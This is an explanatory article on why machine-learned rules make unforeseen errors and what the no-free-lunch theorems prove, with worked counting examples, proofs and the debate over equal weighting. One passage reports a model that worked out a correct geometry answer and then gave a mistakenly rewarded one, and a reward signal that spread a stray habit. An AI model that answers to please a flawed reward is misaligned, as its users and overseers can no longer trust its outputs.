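# Why learning algorithms make unforeseen errors on new data, and what the no-free-lunch theorems imply

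## How a rule learned from examples differs from a rule a programmer writes

In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing it. A learning algorithm is the procedure that takes the examples and returns a rule for making predictions. Spam filters, speech recognisers and the language models behind chatbots all come from learning algorithms. They all make mistakes on new cases, and some of the mistakes surprise the people who built them. Better engineering prevents many of these errors but cannot prevent all of them, because any finite set of examples fits many rules that disagree about cases outside the set. The no-free-lunch theorems are a family of mathematical results that make this precise.

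### Supervised learning

In supervised learning, the simplest setting, someone collects pairs, each consisting of an input and its correct output, called the label. For a spam filter, the input is an e-mail and the label is "spam" or "not spam". For a house-price model, the input is a list of facts about a house and the label is the price it sold for. These pairs are the training data, and the learning algorithm searches for a rule f whose outputs are close to the labels.

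A loss function defines "close". The loss L(f(x), y) is a number that measures how far the rule's output f(x) lies from the label y: the square of the difference, perhaps, for a price, or simply 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The average over n training examples is the training error:

(1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Training usually means adjusting the numbers inside f until this average is low. The algorithm can choose only from a set of rules called its hypothesis class, such as all straight lines or all the rules that a neural network of a given design can compute. A neural network is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers in it, sometimes billions of them.

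A low training error is weak evidence that a rule will work on new cases. A rule that stored the training data and looked up the answers would have a training error of zero and be useless on tomorrow's e-mail. Engineers therefore keep some labelled examples out of training and count the rule's errors on those, which is called a held-out test. To treat the result as a forecast of errors in use, they must also assume that training, test and later cases all come independently from one unchanging distribution. Statisticians abbreviate this to i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". Independence means that one case carries no information about which case comes next. An unchanging distribution means that each kind of e-mail turns up with the same probability in training, in the test and in use. If both conditions hold, the error rate on the held-out examples estimates the error rate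 in use, just as a poll of randomly chosen voters estimates the opinion of all voters.

Patterns in the training examples often do not hold for new data. Spammers reword their messages once a filter starts to catch them. In *Creating Software with Machine Learning*, a lecture he gave as Google's director of research, Norvig (2017) warned that a trained system can easily degrade because circumstances keep changing after data collection stops.

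### What people write and what they leave to the algorithm

In ordinary software, as Norvig describes it, a programmer writes down every step for carrying out an idea. In machine learning, a person supplies examples and some instructions for processing them, and the computer produces the program. This is useful largely because people can do things they cannot describe. Norvig recognises his friends' faces without knowing how, so he could not write down the steps, but he could collect labelled photographs.

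His example is a program that decides whether "bank" in a sentence means a riverbank or a place that keeps money. It starts with two dictionary definitions and puts the words of each into a separate bag. For each new sentence containing "bank", the program computes which bag would be more likely to produce the sentence's words in random draws, then adds those words to that bag. This is slightly looser than supervised learning, since only the two definitions are labelled. Four variants of the method got 80 to 85 percent of cases right with a million words of text, and accuracy levelled off at around 95 to 97 percent with much more text.

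Programmers wrote the counting procedure, chose the text and decided that the rule should consist of two bags of words, but the link between "loans" and the money sense came from the text. When the finished program puts a sentence in the wrong bag, the counting code has run as its programmers intended, so there is no faulty line to correct. Similarly, people choose a large neural network's data, objective (the quantity, such as the average loss, that training is meant to improve) and family of rules, but they don't write the particular rule, which results from those choices.

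With two bags of words, a person can look up the counts and see which words most affected the decision. Larger models are harder to inspect. Norvig explains that in a traditional program, an engineer who finds good data going into a module and bad data coming out has located the bug. In a machine learning system, "everything affects everything", so an engineer can't isolate the bug this way. He concluded that engineers could neither debug these systems nor get explanations from them. That now looks too strong, since companies have traced some odd behaviour to its source (two cases come up below), but they did so largely by going back to the training, where people had made choices.

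### Three examples, two rules

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates how much examples leave open with a case small enough to check by hand. Inputs and outputs are the whole numbers 0 to 18, and arithmetic is modulo 19, so any result outside that range is replaced by its remainder on division by 19 (20 becomes 1, and −1 becomes 18). The task is to predict f(0) from three training examples: f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11.

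Most people answer 0, because the rule f(x) = x fits. But so does this one:

g(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

At 4, 8 and 11, one of the brackets is zero, so the product is zero and g(x) = x. At 0, the product is (−4)(−8)(−11) = −352, and adding 361, which is 19 × 19, gives 9, so g(0) = 9. Because 19 is prime, the product is zero modulo 19 only when one of the brackets is, so the two rules disagree on all sixteen inputs outside the training data.

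Another example rules out some rules but leaves many others that fit. Suppose an engineer holds back f(5) = 5 as a test. The rule g fails because g(5) = 4, but the rule x + (x − 4)(x − 5)(x − 8)(x − 11) passes and gives 12 at 0. The original three examples leave sixteen inputs, each of which can go to any of nineteen outputs, so 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the data. Exactly one nineteenth of these functions give each possible value at 0, so the data alone provide no reason to prefer one value over another.

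Restricting an algorithm to a small hypothesis class does not by itself rule out g. Ebtekar and colleagues take seriously the objection that g is contrived and that a sensible algorithm would keep to a small, simple class. There are 19 × 19 = 361 straight lines of the form ax + b, and f(x) = x is the only one that fits the three examples. There are also 361 rules of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, and the only one that fits is g, which multiplies out to x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9. An algorithm confined to the lines therefore returns 0 for f(0), while one confined to these cubics returns 9. Learning theory recommends small classes because a rule from a small class tends to do about as well on fresh data from the same source as it did in training, but that doesn't help choose between these two classes, which are the same size. If the algorithm may choose among all 130,321 polynomials up to the third degree,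 nineteen of them fit, one for each possible value of f(0).

The second class does feel like cheating, because its leading terms come from g, which was built using the three examples. But the feeling that straight lines are the natural choice did not come from those examples either. A general preference for low-degree polynomials is also unsafe. Most people would call "round down to the nearest ten" a simple rule, yet low-degree polynomials fit it very badly.

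A learning algorithm's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule to another when both fit the training data. The word "bias" does not imply prejudice here. In a survey of the subject, Gordon and desJardins quote the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as any basis for choosing between generalisations other than strict consistency with the examples. They distinguish representational bias, which concerns the rules an algorithm can express, from procedural bias, which concerns how it searches among them. Considering only straight lines is a representational bias. Trying low-degree polynomials first and stopping at the first that fits is a procedural bias, and it leads to the same answer on the three examples above. In a neural network, the bias is spread over the network's design, its starting values and the method of adjustment, and nobody has fully described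 it.

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume pointed out the underlying difficulty, which is that experience of past cases does not logically guarantee anything about cases not yet observed. The sun has risen every day so far, but that does not prove it will rise tomorrow. We cannot justify such inferences by saying they have worked before, because that is another inference from past cases to new ones. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a similar result for learning algorithms. An algorithm that chooses its inductive bias by looking at earlier problems needs a further bias to make that choice.

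### Coding bugs, unforeseen errors and unexplained errors

People use the word "error" for quite different situations. A coding bug is a fault in instructions that somebody wrote. An unforeseen error is one where the system's builders predicted neither the kind of error nor the circumstances in which it occurred. An unexplained error is one whose cause nobody can identify, even after the error has appeared. A single error can be both a bug and unforeseen, because "bug" describes where the fault lies, while "unforeseen" and "unexplained" describe what people knew before and after the error appeared.

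*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces a failure at Cloudflare, a company whose network carries traffic for many websites. Cloudflare uses a machine learning model to score how likely it is that a request comes from a bot. The model reads a file that lists the features it uses, normally about 60. The database query that builds this file asked for a table's columns without specifying the database. This did no harm until a change of permissions made a second database visible and the query returned duplicate rows. The file grew past a fixed limit of 200 features, the code that checked the limit did not handle the resulting error, and the program crashed. Websites returned error pages for about three hours. The engineers first suspected an attack, but once they found the cause, Prince could publish both the query and the code that failed.

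The system that failed included a learned model, but the model was not at fault. On an older version of Cloudflare's software, the same bug gave every request a bot score of zero instead of causing a crash, so customers who blocked bots would have turned away many genuine visitors. From outside, that would have looked just like a badly trained model.

An unforeseen error can occur without a bug, as it did at a football match in Scotland in 2020. Inverness Caledonian Thistle had replaced its cameraman with an automatic camera programmed to follow the ball. NDTV's *AI Camera Ruins Football Game By Mistaking Referee's Bald Head For Ball* (2020) reports that the camera kept following a match official's bald head, and viewers complained of missing goals. The likely explanation is that a bald head seen from a distance, like a ball, is a pale round object moving near the pitch. This seems obvious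 in hindsight, but evidently nobody anticipated it.

Some learned habits take longer to explain. Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, OpenAI's language models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors, though no programmer had asked for this or written code that mentioned the creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after that release. The company's first check found the habit but not its cause. A later one showed that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI then examined that personality's training, which used reinforcement learning, a method in which a scoring system rewards some of the model's answers more than others. In 76.2 percent of the datasets the company audited, the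 score meant to encourage nerdiness was higher for answers with creature words than for answers to the same problem without them. The habit had also spread to responses outside the Nerdy setting, probably in part because model-written text went back into later training data.

A wrong label can have a similar effect. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a geometry problem on which the model repeatedly worked out the correct answer, 24, and then gave 48. The training process had wrongly assigned a higher reward to 48. Researchers traced the answer to a component inside the model that promoted "48" while the model was still processing the question. Such a complete explanation is unusual. Anthropic saw this behaviour during training and not in ordinary trial use.

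Explanations of a system's errors can also be incomplete. Norvig showed his audience a photograph of a horse in purple pyjamas, which a captioning system had described as "a couple of giraffes standing next to each other". He could explain why the caption mentioned giraffes, since the pattern on the pyjamas resembled a giraffe's coat and the system had not been trained on pictures of horses in pyjamas, but he did not know why it mentioned two.

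Outsiders had less evidence to explain the behaviour of OpenAI's o1, a model that writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. In January 2025 users noticed that it sometimes reasoned in Chinese or Persian when the question was in English. Slashdot's *OpenAI's AI Reasoning Model 'Thinks' In Chinese Sometimes*, which relays a TechCrunch report, lists some theories, including the quantity of Chinese text in the training data and the use of Chinese data-labelling firms. OpenAI had not offered an explanation. Soldaini, a researcher whom Gizmodo quotes, said that nobody could confirm such an observation about a deployed system because these models are so opaque. His complaint was partly about secrecy, since outsiders had no access to the training data or the rewards, which OpenAI later searched to find its goblins. The press reports leave open whether anyone inside the company knew more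 about the o1 case.

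## The no-free-lunch theorems and their proofs

In the puzzle about f(0), the three examples gave no reason to prefer any of the nineteen possible answers. The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this to every learning algorithm, and the simplest theorem can be proved by counting alone.

### Counting the rules that fit

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, use bowls of oatmeal as an example. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull in colour, and reeking or not, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible bowls. Each is either tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label all eight. A learning algorithm is given the labels of six bowls and has to predict the other two. Only four of the 256 labellings agree with those six labels, one for each way of labelling the two unseen bowls.

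Suppose all six bowls tasted bad. The table shows the share of the two unseen bowls that each of three algorithms gets wrong under each remaining labelling.

| True labels of the unseen bowls | Algorithm predicts bad, bad | Algorithm predicts tasty, tasty | Algorithm predicts tasty, bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad, bad | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| bad, tasty | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| tasty, bad | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| tasty, tasty | 1 | 0 | ½ |
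| Average | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Every column has one 0, two ½s and one 1. The only remaining pair of predictions, "bad, tasty", gives the same figures in another order. However cleverly an algorithm studies the six bowls, it must make one of these four pairs of predictions.

The argument holds however the six seen bowls tasted. The 256 labellings fall into 64 groups of four, and the labellings in each group agree on those six bowls. All four give the algorithm the same training data, so it makes the same two predictions each time and averages ½ over the group. Its average over all 256 labellings is therefore also ½.

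In general, let there be n possible inputs and k possible labels, and let the training data cover m of the inputs. Each of the n − m unseen inputs can have any label, so k^(n−m) functions fit the data. If we fix the label of one unseen input, k^(n−m−1) of them remain, so each possible label of that input occurs in 1/k of the functions that fit. In the puzzle about f(0), n = k = 19 and m = 3, so 19¹⁶ functions fit the data and each possible value of f(0) occurred in one nineteenth of them. More data reduces the number of functions that fit, but each possible label of an unseen input still occurs in 1/k of them. If 18 of the 19 values were known, 19 functions would still fit, one for each possible value of the last.

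Ebtekar and colleagues show how this affects two standard ways of drawing statistical conclusions. A Bayesian statistician assigns every function a prior probability and revises it as data come in. If she gives all functions equal probability, the data eliminate the functions that conflict with them and leave the others equally probable, so every label of an unseen input still has probability 1/k. Another statistician picks a function at random from those that fit the training data and tries it on a held-out test, which it almost certainly fails. He can keep picking until a function passes, but that function still does no better than chance on inputs outside both the training data and the test.

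The same counting argument applies to learning from earlier problems. Suppose an algorithm sees a hundred people's tastes for all eight bowls and then has to predict the next person's. Each person is now an input, and each of the 256 complete labellings is a possible label. The possibilities that fit the first hundred people split evenly over all 256 labellings for the next one. Ebtekar and colleagues use this argument to prove that experience alone cannot supply an algorithm's first inductive bias.

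### The averaged theorem

*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) gave the result its best-known form. Wolpert had published an earlier version in 1992, and Schaffer, citing him, presented a version in 1994 as a "conservation law for generalization performance". Wolpert credits the computer scientist David Haussler with the name "no free lunch", from the saying "there is no such thing as a free lunch". It refers to the fact that an algorithm's good results on some problems are offset by bad results on others.

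Wolpert's setting is more general than the oatmeal table because it allows noisy labels. The same kind of bowl might taste good on some mornings and bad on others, so a problem now specifies, for each input, the probability of each label. Suppose an algorithm's prediction for some unseen bowl is wrong with probability 0.2. Swapping the probabilities of "tasty" and "bad" for that bowl gives a mirror-image problem in which the same prediction is wrong with probability 0.8. If all problems have equal weight, these two average out to ½, and so do all the other mirror-image pairs. For two labels, the theorem is:

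E[off-training-set error of A] = ½, for every learning algorithm A

E stands for the average over all problems, weighted equally, and over the training sets that each problem can produce. Off-training-set error is the error rate on inputs outside the training data, and the training set must be too small to cover every input. With k possible labels, the average error is 1 − 1/k. The equal weighting applies only to how inputs get their labels, so the inputs themselves may occur with any frequencies.

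If the labellings are not weighted equally, algorithms can differ greatly in their expected error. Suppose that "no bowl is ever tasty" has probability ½ and the other 255 labellings share the remaining ½ equally. After six bad bowls, an algorithm that predicts two more bad ones has an expected error of 2/258, or less than 1 percent, while an algorithm that predicts two tasty ones has an expected error above 99 percent. Unequal weights do not always produce such a difference. Suppose that only the 128 labellings with an even number of tasty bowls can occur, all equally probable. After six bad bowls, the last two are either both bad or both tasty, and all four pairs of predictions have an expected error of ½. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 paper in which Rao and colleagues proved that algorithms also have equal expected error under a wider class of weightings that have a certain symmetry.

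Most of learning theory counts errors over all inputs, including those in the training data, so remembering the training data lowers the error. If all eight bowls are equally likely to turn up, an algorithm that remembers the six it has seen has an average error of 1/8, because it guesses on only two of the eight. An algorithm that contradicts everything it has seen averages 7/8. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, defends leaving out the training data because an algorithm's ability to reproduce them is usually of no interest and may mislead. This seems right for the oatmeal table, where six labels are known for certain. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the case is weaker with noisy labels, since the algorithm still has something to estimate about inputs it has seen.

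The choice of error measure affects what a good training result can show. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, measures the richness of a hypothesis class as the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. Wolpert's 1996 paper shows that, without an assumption about the problem, a low training error, a large training set and a small VC dimension do not together make a low off-training-set error probable.

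The theorem also depends on the loss function. With 0/1 loss a prediction is either right or wrong, but squared loss rewards hedging. Suppose "tasty" is coded as 1 and "bad" as 0, and algorithms can answer with any number from 0 to 1. Over equally weighted problems, an algorithm that always answers 0 or 1 has an average squared error of ½. An algorithm that always answers ½ has a squared error of ¼ every time, so it does better without having learned anything. Wolpert calls exceptions of this kind free lunches. If the loss is instead the distance between answer and label, the advantage disappears and both algorithms average ½.

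### Performance as a match between algorithm and problem

Computer scientists and philosophers dispute whether equal weighting describes anything real. Wolpert himself treats it as a tool for proving things about other weightings. Underneath the theorem lies a formula that holds for any weighting. For a finite set of noise-free labellings, it reads:

P(c | d) = Σ P(h | d) × P(f | d) × M(f, h), summed over all f and h

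Here d is the training data, f is a possible true labelling, h is a rule the algorithm might return, and c is a value of the off-training-set error. P(h | d) is the probability that the algorithm returns h when given d. It describes the algorithm completely and contains nothing about the world. P(f | d) is the probability that f is the true labelling given d, and it does not depend on the algorithm. M(f, h) is 1 if h has error c when f is true, and 0 otherwise.

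Mathematicians call this kind of sum an inner product: multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results. In the oatmeal case, one list holds the algorithm's errors under the four remaining labellings and the other holds the probabilities of those labellings. For the algorithm that predicts two more bad bowls, equal probabilities give

¼ × 0 + ¼ × ½ + ¼ × ½ + ¼ × 1 = ½

and the lopsided ones from the earlier example give

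255/258 × 0 + 1/258 × ½ + 1/258 × ½ + 1/258 × 1 = 2/258.

The algorithm and its errors are the same in both lines. An algorithm does well if its small errors fall on the labellings that are probable in the world where people use it, and Wolpert calls such an algorithm "aligned" with that world. The formula also explains the averaged theorem, because each algorithm's list of errors contains 0, ½, ½ and 1 in some order, and when the probabilities are all equal, the order does not affect the sum.

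Wolpert applied the theorem to cross-validation, a common way to choose between learning algorithms. An engineer holds out one part of the training data, trains each candidate algorithm on the rest, and counts its errors on the held-out part. She repeats this with other parts, then picks the candidate with the fewest errors and trains it on all the data. Anti-cross-validation is the same procedure, except that she picks the candidate with the most errors. If the list of candidates is fixed, both procedures are themselves learning algorithms, because each turns training data into a rule by a fixed recipe. The theorem therefore applies to both, and anti-cross-validation does as well as cross-validation when averaged over all problems with equal weight.

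The oatmeal table contains a small case of this. Suppose one candidate always predicts the most common training label and the other always predicts the opposite. After six bad bowls, cross-validation selects the first candidate, because training it on any five of the bowls leads it to predict the sixth correctly, and anti-cross-validation selects the second. The first two columns of the table show that each procedure wins under one of the four remaining labellings and that they tie under the other two. Wolpert concedes that it is difficult to construct problems on which anti-cross-validation wins. His theorem guarantees that there are "as many" of them as there are problems on which cross-validation wins, but only when each win is weighted by its size. One algorithm may beat another by a certain margin on some problem and never lose to it by that margin on any. Wolpert speculates that such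 differences might eventually justify preferring cross-validation.

In 1997 Wolpert and Macready proved a counterpart for search and optimisation, where the task is to find an input that gives some function a low (or high) value. A search algorithm uses the values found so far to pick the next untried input. Averaged over all possible functions with equal weight, every search algorithm performs equally well after the same number of trials, by any measure of performance based on the values found. Even if the aim is a low value, an algorithm that always heads downhill does no better on this average than one that always heads uphill. As Wolpert explains, performance in practice again depends on an inner product, here between the details of the algorithm and P(f), the probability that f is the function to be searched. Researchers have put thousands of person-years into the travelling salesman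 problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, and have presumably ended up with algorithms that suit the maps they care about. Search algorithms also perform equally well when averaged over all distributions P(f), so one that does better than another for some distributions does correspondingly worse for the rest.

### A hard problem for every algorithm

A critic can dismiss the averaged theorem by rejecting the average. *The Bias-Complexity Trade-off* (2014), a chapter of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, proves a theorem that avoids this objection because it doesn't average over problems. For any learning algorithm that sorts inputs into two classes, and any number of training examples less than half the number of possible inputs, there is a problem that some rule solves without error, but on which the algorithm, with probability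 at least 1/7, returns a rule with an error rate of at least 1/8.

This error rate counts all inputs, seen and unseen, so the theorem doesn't rely on the off-training-set measure either. In the lecture notes *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch*, Sutherland (2024) stresses that the hard problem depends on both the algorithm and the sample size. The same problem may be easy for a different algorithm. An extreme example is one that ignores its data and always returns the rule that happens to be right.

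To prove the theorem for m = 100 training examples, we choose any 200 inputs and label each by tossing a fair coin. We draw every case, in both training and use, from these inputs with probability 1/200 each. The training examples cover at most 100 different inputs, so at least 100 remain unseen, and a new case is one of these with probability at least ½.

Averaged over all labellings, the algorithm is wrong on an unseen input x exactly half the time. Hirata (2026) shows this in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, using a version of the proof written for a computer to check line by line. The proof pairs each labelling with the one that differs from it only at x. Both produce the same training data, so the algorithm makes the same prediction at x for both, which is right for one and wrong for the other. If at least half the inputs are unseen, the average error over all labellings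 is therefore at least ½ × ½ = ¼.

Since the average over labellings is at least ¼, at least one labelling must give the algorithm an expected error of at least ¼. Keep that labelling and forget the coin tosses. It remains to turn an expected error into a probability. Let p be the probability that the algorithm returns a rule with an error above 1/8. When this happens the error is at most 1, and otherwise it is at most 1/8, so

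¼ ≤ p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1/8,

which rearranges to p ≥ 1/7. The proof does average over labellings with equal weight, but only to establish that a bad one exists. The conclusion is about that one labelling, and it holds however anyone weights the problems.

Half of all possible inputs is more than any realistic training set contains. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels, each black or white, can take 2⁷⁸⁴ forms, a number with 237 digits. Almost all of those pictures are random speckle that no camera would produce, so real inputs are distributed very unevenly. Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, prove a version of the theorem for uneven distributions. The amount of data needed for successful learning is of the order of the exponential of the distribution's Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads over the possible cases. For N equally likely cases this exponential is N.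 For an uneven distribution it is smaller, and can be thought of as the effective number of different cases. Learning from concentrated data therefore takes fewer examples, but the number needed still grows with this effective number of cases.

Restricting the hypothesis class helps only if the remaining class is small enough. Sutherland proves the theorem for any class with a VC dimension of at least 2m, where m is the number of training examples. For any learning algorithm, some problem that a rule in the class solves perfectly still produces an error of at least 1/8, with probability at least 1/7. Her lower bound on the error shrinks as m grows. For a class of VC dimension d (at least 2) and any m above d/2, some such problem produces an error above (d − 1)/(32m) with probability above 1/100. If d is 1,001 and m is 10,000, this bound is about 0.3 percent. If the VC dimension is infinite,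 there is a hard problem for every sample size, but it may be a different problem each time, so the algorithm need not fail on any single problem at every sample size.

### Predicting infinite sequences

One can test whether waiting for more data is a general remedy in a setting where the data never stop. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a finite version, in which someone predicts each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty, using only the record of earlier days. Over three days, there are 8 possible histories and 2⁷ = 128 prediction methods. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one.

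Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, studies methods that predict infinite sequences of 0s and 1s one bit at a time. He doesn't average over sequences, so he doesn't need to weight them. In the simplest case, a method succeeds on a sequence if it predicts every bit correctly after some finite number of mistakes. Even by this generous standard, every method succeeds on only countably many sequences, meaning they could be numbered first, second, third and so on, and fails on uncountably many, which are too many to number this way.

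To see why, suppose a method makes its last mistake at the thousandth bit of a sequence. It predicts every later bit correctly, so the method and the first thousand bits together determine the entire sequence. In the same way, each finite opening has at most one continuation that the method predicts without error. There are only countably many finite openings, so the method eventually stops making mistakes on only countably many of the uncountably many infinite sequences.

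Belot also compares methods. Any method has what he calls an evil twin, which always predicts the opposite bit, and the two never succeed on the same sequence. This resembles Wolpert's theorem. But some methods are strictly better than others. Given any method and a countable list of sequences on which it fails, one can build a new method that follows the old one until it makes a mistake, then predicts from the first sequence on the list that matches the data so far, and switches back after the next mistake. If either way of predicting would eventually get every bit right, the new method cannot go on making mistakes forever. It therefore succeeds wherever the old method did and on every sequence in the list. The same trick can improve the new method, so there is no best method. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the existence of strictly better methods goes against the claim that all algorithms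 are equivalent.

A looser standard lets a method make infinitely many mistakes as long as their share of all predictions tends to zero. Each method then succeeds on uncountably many sequences and fails on uncountably many, so counting no longer distinguishes successes from failures. Belot instead uses the topological notion of a "meagre" set, one that is negligibly small in a precise sense, which he explains with a game. Two players build an infinite sequence by taking turns to add a block of bits of any finite length. A set of sequences is meagre if the second player can always force the result to fall outside it. To keep the result outside the set of sequences on which a method succeeds, she doubles the sequence's length on every turn, making each new bit the opposite of what the method predicts. After each of her turns, at least half of the method's predictions have been wrong, so the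 share of mistakes cannot tend to zero. The sequences on which any given method succeeds therefore form a meagre set.

Most of these sequences follow no pattern that a computer could produce. Belot shows that any method's successes are still negligible, under a computable version of meagreness, if both the methods and the sequences have to be computable. This is true even though there are then only countably many of each, and any method succeeds on as many sequences as it fails on. He proves similar results for methods that forecast the probability of the next bit instead of the bit itself.

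## What the theorems do and do not imply

People cite the no-free-lunch theorems to support three claims. The weakest is that data alone never guarantee a correct prediction on an unseen case. Counting proves this, because for every possible answer, some of the rules that fit the data predict it. A stronger claim is that no learning algorithm suits every problem, which the textbook theorem about hard problems proves. The strongest claim, that all learning algorithms are equally good, is true only of their average performance over all problems, with every problem weighted equally or with weights that have a similar symmetry.

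Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the real lesson is that no algorithm suits every problem. They argue that any algorithm that works from data alone does badly on some problem on which another such algorithm does well. So an algorithm's bias makes it do badly on some problems that another algorithm could learn. They add that this doesn't hold in some artificial settings, such as one that allows only problems suited to a particular algorithm.

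Algorithms that are equal on average can also differ greatly on individual problems. Suppose there are only three kinds of oatmeal bowl, each good or bad, and an algorithm is given the taste of two, chosen at random, and predicts the third. If the two taste the same, an "imitator" algorithm predicts that the third will match them, and a "contrarian" algorithm predicts that it won't. If the two differ, both algorithms predict "bad". The table gives the chance that each algorithm is wrong.

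| True labels of the three bowls | Imitator | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|
| All alike (2 labellings) | 0 | 1 |
| One tasty, two bad (3 labellings) | ⅓ | 0 |
| Two tasty, one bad (3 labellings) | 1 | ⅔ |
| Average over all 8 | ½ | ½ |

The contrarian does better on six of the eight labellings by ⅓ each, while the imitator does better on the other two by 1 each. A research brief from the Santa Fe Institute, where Wolpert works, describes the theorems as allowing one algorithm to be a bit better than another in most circumstances if it is far worse in the rest. Even though the averages are equal, someone who wanted to limit how far she could fall behind the other algorithm would choose the imitator.

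### The dispute over equal weighting

Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995) soon argued that the equal weighting defines "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible" (quoted in Sterkenburg and Grünwald), because it makes every unseen label a coin toss, whatever labels came before. On this view, the theorem shows only that all algorithms do equally well where there is nothing to learn.

A uniform distribution can allow learning or rule it out, depending on what receives equal weight. Suppose someone has eaten a bad bowl on each of six mornings. If every possible sequence of good and bad mornings has equal weight, the chance of a seventh bad bowl is ½, regardless of the first six. If instead every long-run frequency of bad bowls between 0 and 100 percent has equal weight, as the mathematician Laplace assumed, the chance is (6 + 1)/(6 + 2) = 7/8.

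Wolpert replies that his critics mistake a mathematical tool for a belief about the universe. Wolpert (2021) argues in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* that critics can't just say that real problems have unequal weights, because unequal weights might equally favour a rival algorithm. They might also favour none at all, as when only labellings with an even number of tasty bowls can occur. Critics have to name a particular distribution and argue for it. His theorem about averages over distributions, which covers both learning and search, loosely means that as many distributions favour one algorithm as another.

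This theorem shows less than it seems to. In *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, the philosopher Schurz (2023) objects that averaging over all distributions with equal weight just brings back the uniform distribution. Wolpert's own proof includes this step. If we average all possible distributions over the four remaining labellings of the oatmeal table, each labelling has probability ¼ by symmetry. Here too, the result depends on which distributions we average over. If we include only those in which each morning's bowl is bad with the same fixed probability, independently of other mornings, we get Laplace's 7/8 again. Whether "as many" is true therefore depends on how we count distributions.

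The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. In 1996 Wolpert argued that anyone who uses a learning algorithm must show that the true distribution is one on which it beats random guessing. Sterkenburg and Grünwald find it curious that his early critics accepted this burden. Rao and colleagues conjectured that our world has strong regularities and left it to physicists to confirm them. Others proposed that all machine learning assumes real problems come from a non-uniform distribution. Wolpert agrees that they do, and says this is why some algorithms work better than others in practice. But he asked what justifies believing it, and his critics had no answer.

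Sterkenburg and Grünwald respond that the claim of equivalence is Wolpert's, so he must defend the weighting it requires. They also ask what a probability distribution over problems describes. If it describes somebody's degrees of belief, that person must justify them, and philosophers and statisticians long ago stopped treating the uniform distribution as the only rational choice. If it describes physical chances, as Wolpert has suggested, he must explain what these chances are.

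Sterkenburg and Grünwald have the better argument on the boldest claim. Nobody has given a good reason to weight all problems equally, and Wolpert now denies that he was recommending it. A narrower version of his position still holds, which is that no one can prove without assumptions that an algorithm will predict unseen cases well. Showing this doesn't require averaging over problems, because one possible problem on which the algorithm fails is enough.

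### Justifying an algorithm relative to a hypothesis class

The theorems treat a learning algorithm as something that takes in data and returns a rule. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard algorithms need a second input, which they call a model and which is often a hypothesis class. In the puzzle about f(0), the method "return the rule that fits best" gives no answer until someone supplies a class, either the straight lines or the cubics. We can then ask separately whether the class suits the problem and whether the method makes good use of the class.

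For this method, which statisticians call empirical risk minimisation, there is a good answer to the question about the method. Let F be a finite hypothesis class containing |F| rules, and let n be the number of training examples, drawn under the i.i.d. assumption. Then, for 0/1 loss and whatever the problem,

expected error of the chosen rule − error of the best rule in F ≤ √(ln|F| / (2n)).

Here "error" covers all inputs, seen and unseen, and the expectation is over the training sets that the problem might produce. With a million rules and 10,000 examples, ln|F| is about 13.8 and the bound is about 2.6 percentage points. Four times as many examples would halve the bound. A million times as many rules would raise it only to 3.7 points, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of rules.

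The proof has to deal with the fact that the rule with the best training result may just have been lucky. Let D be the amount by which a rule's true error exceeds its training error. For any one rule fixed in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives E[exp(ηnD)] ≤ exp(η²n/8) for every positive number η. Adding this up over all the rules in F covers whichever one the algorithm picks, at the price of a factor |F| on the right. Taking logarithms and dividing by ηn gives

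E[D] ≤ η/8 + ln|F|/(ηn),

which is smallest when η = √(8 ln|F|/n), where it equals √(ln|F|/(2n)). So the chosen rule's true error exceeds its training error by no more than this on average. Its training error is also no higher than that of the best rule in F, whose training error equals its true error on average. The bound follows.

The opposite method, which returns the rule that fits the training data worst, has no such defence. The same proof in reverse shows that its expected error is within √(ln|F|/(2n)) of the error of the worst rule in the class. Suppose the best of the million rules has an error of 5 percent and the worst has an error of 95 percent. With 10,000 examples, choosing the best fit gives an expected error of at most 7.6 percent, while choosing the worst fit gives at least 92.4 percent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call it "an aberration" to hold that the two methods are equally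 justified.

But under Wolpert's equal weighting, both methods have an average error of ½ on unseen inputs. The bound holds for every problem, so it must also hold on average, which seems to contradict Wolpert's result. The bound also counts errors on the training inputs, but this can't fully explain the apparent contradiction, because including those inputs often changes the error rate very little. With 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely, and fewer than a million examples, it changes the error rate by less than about one in a million on average.

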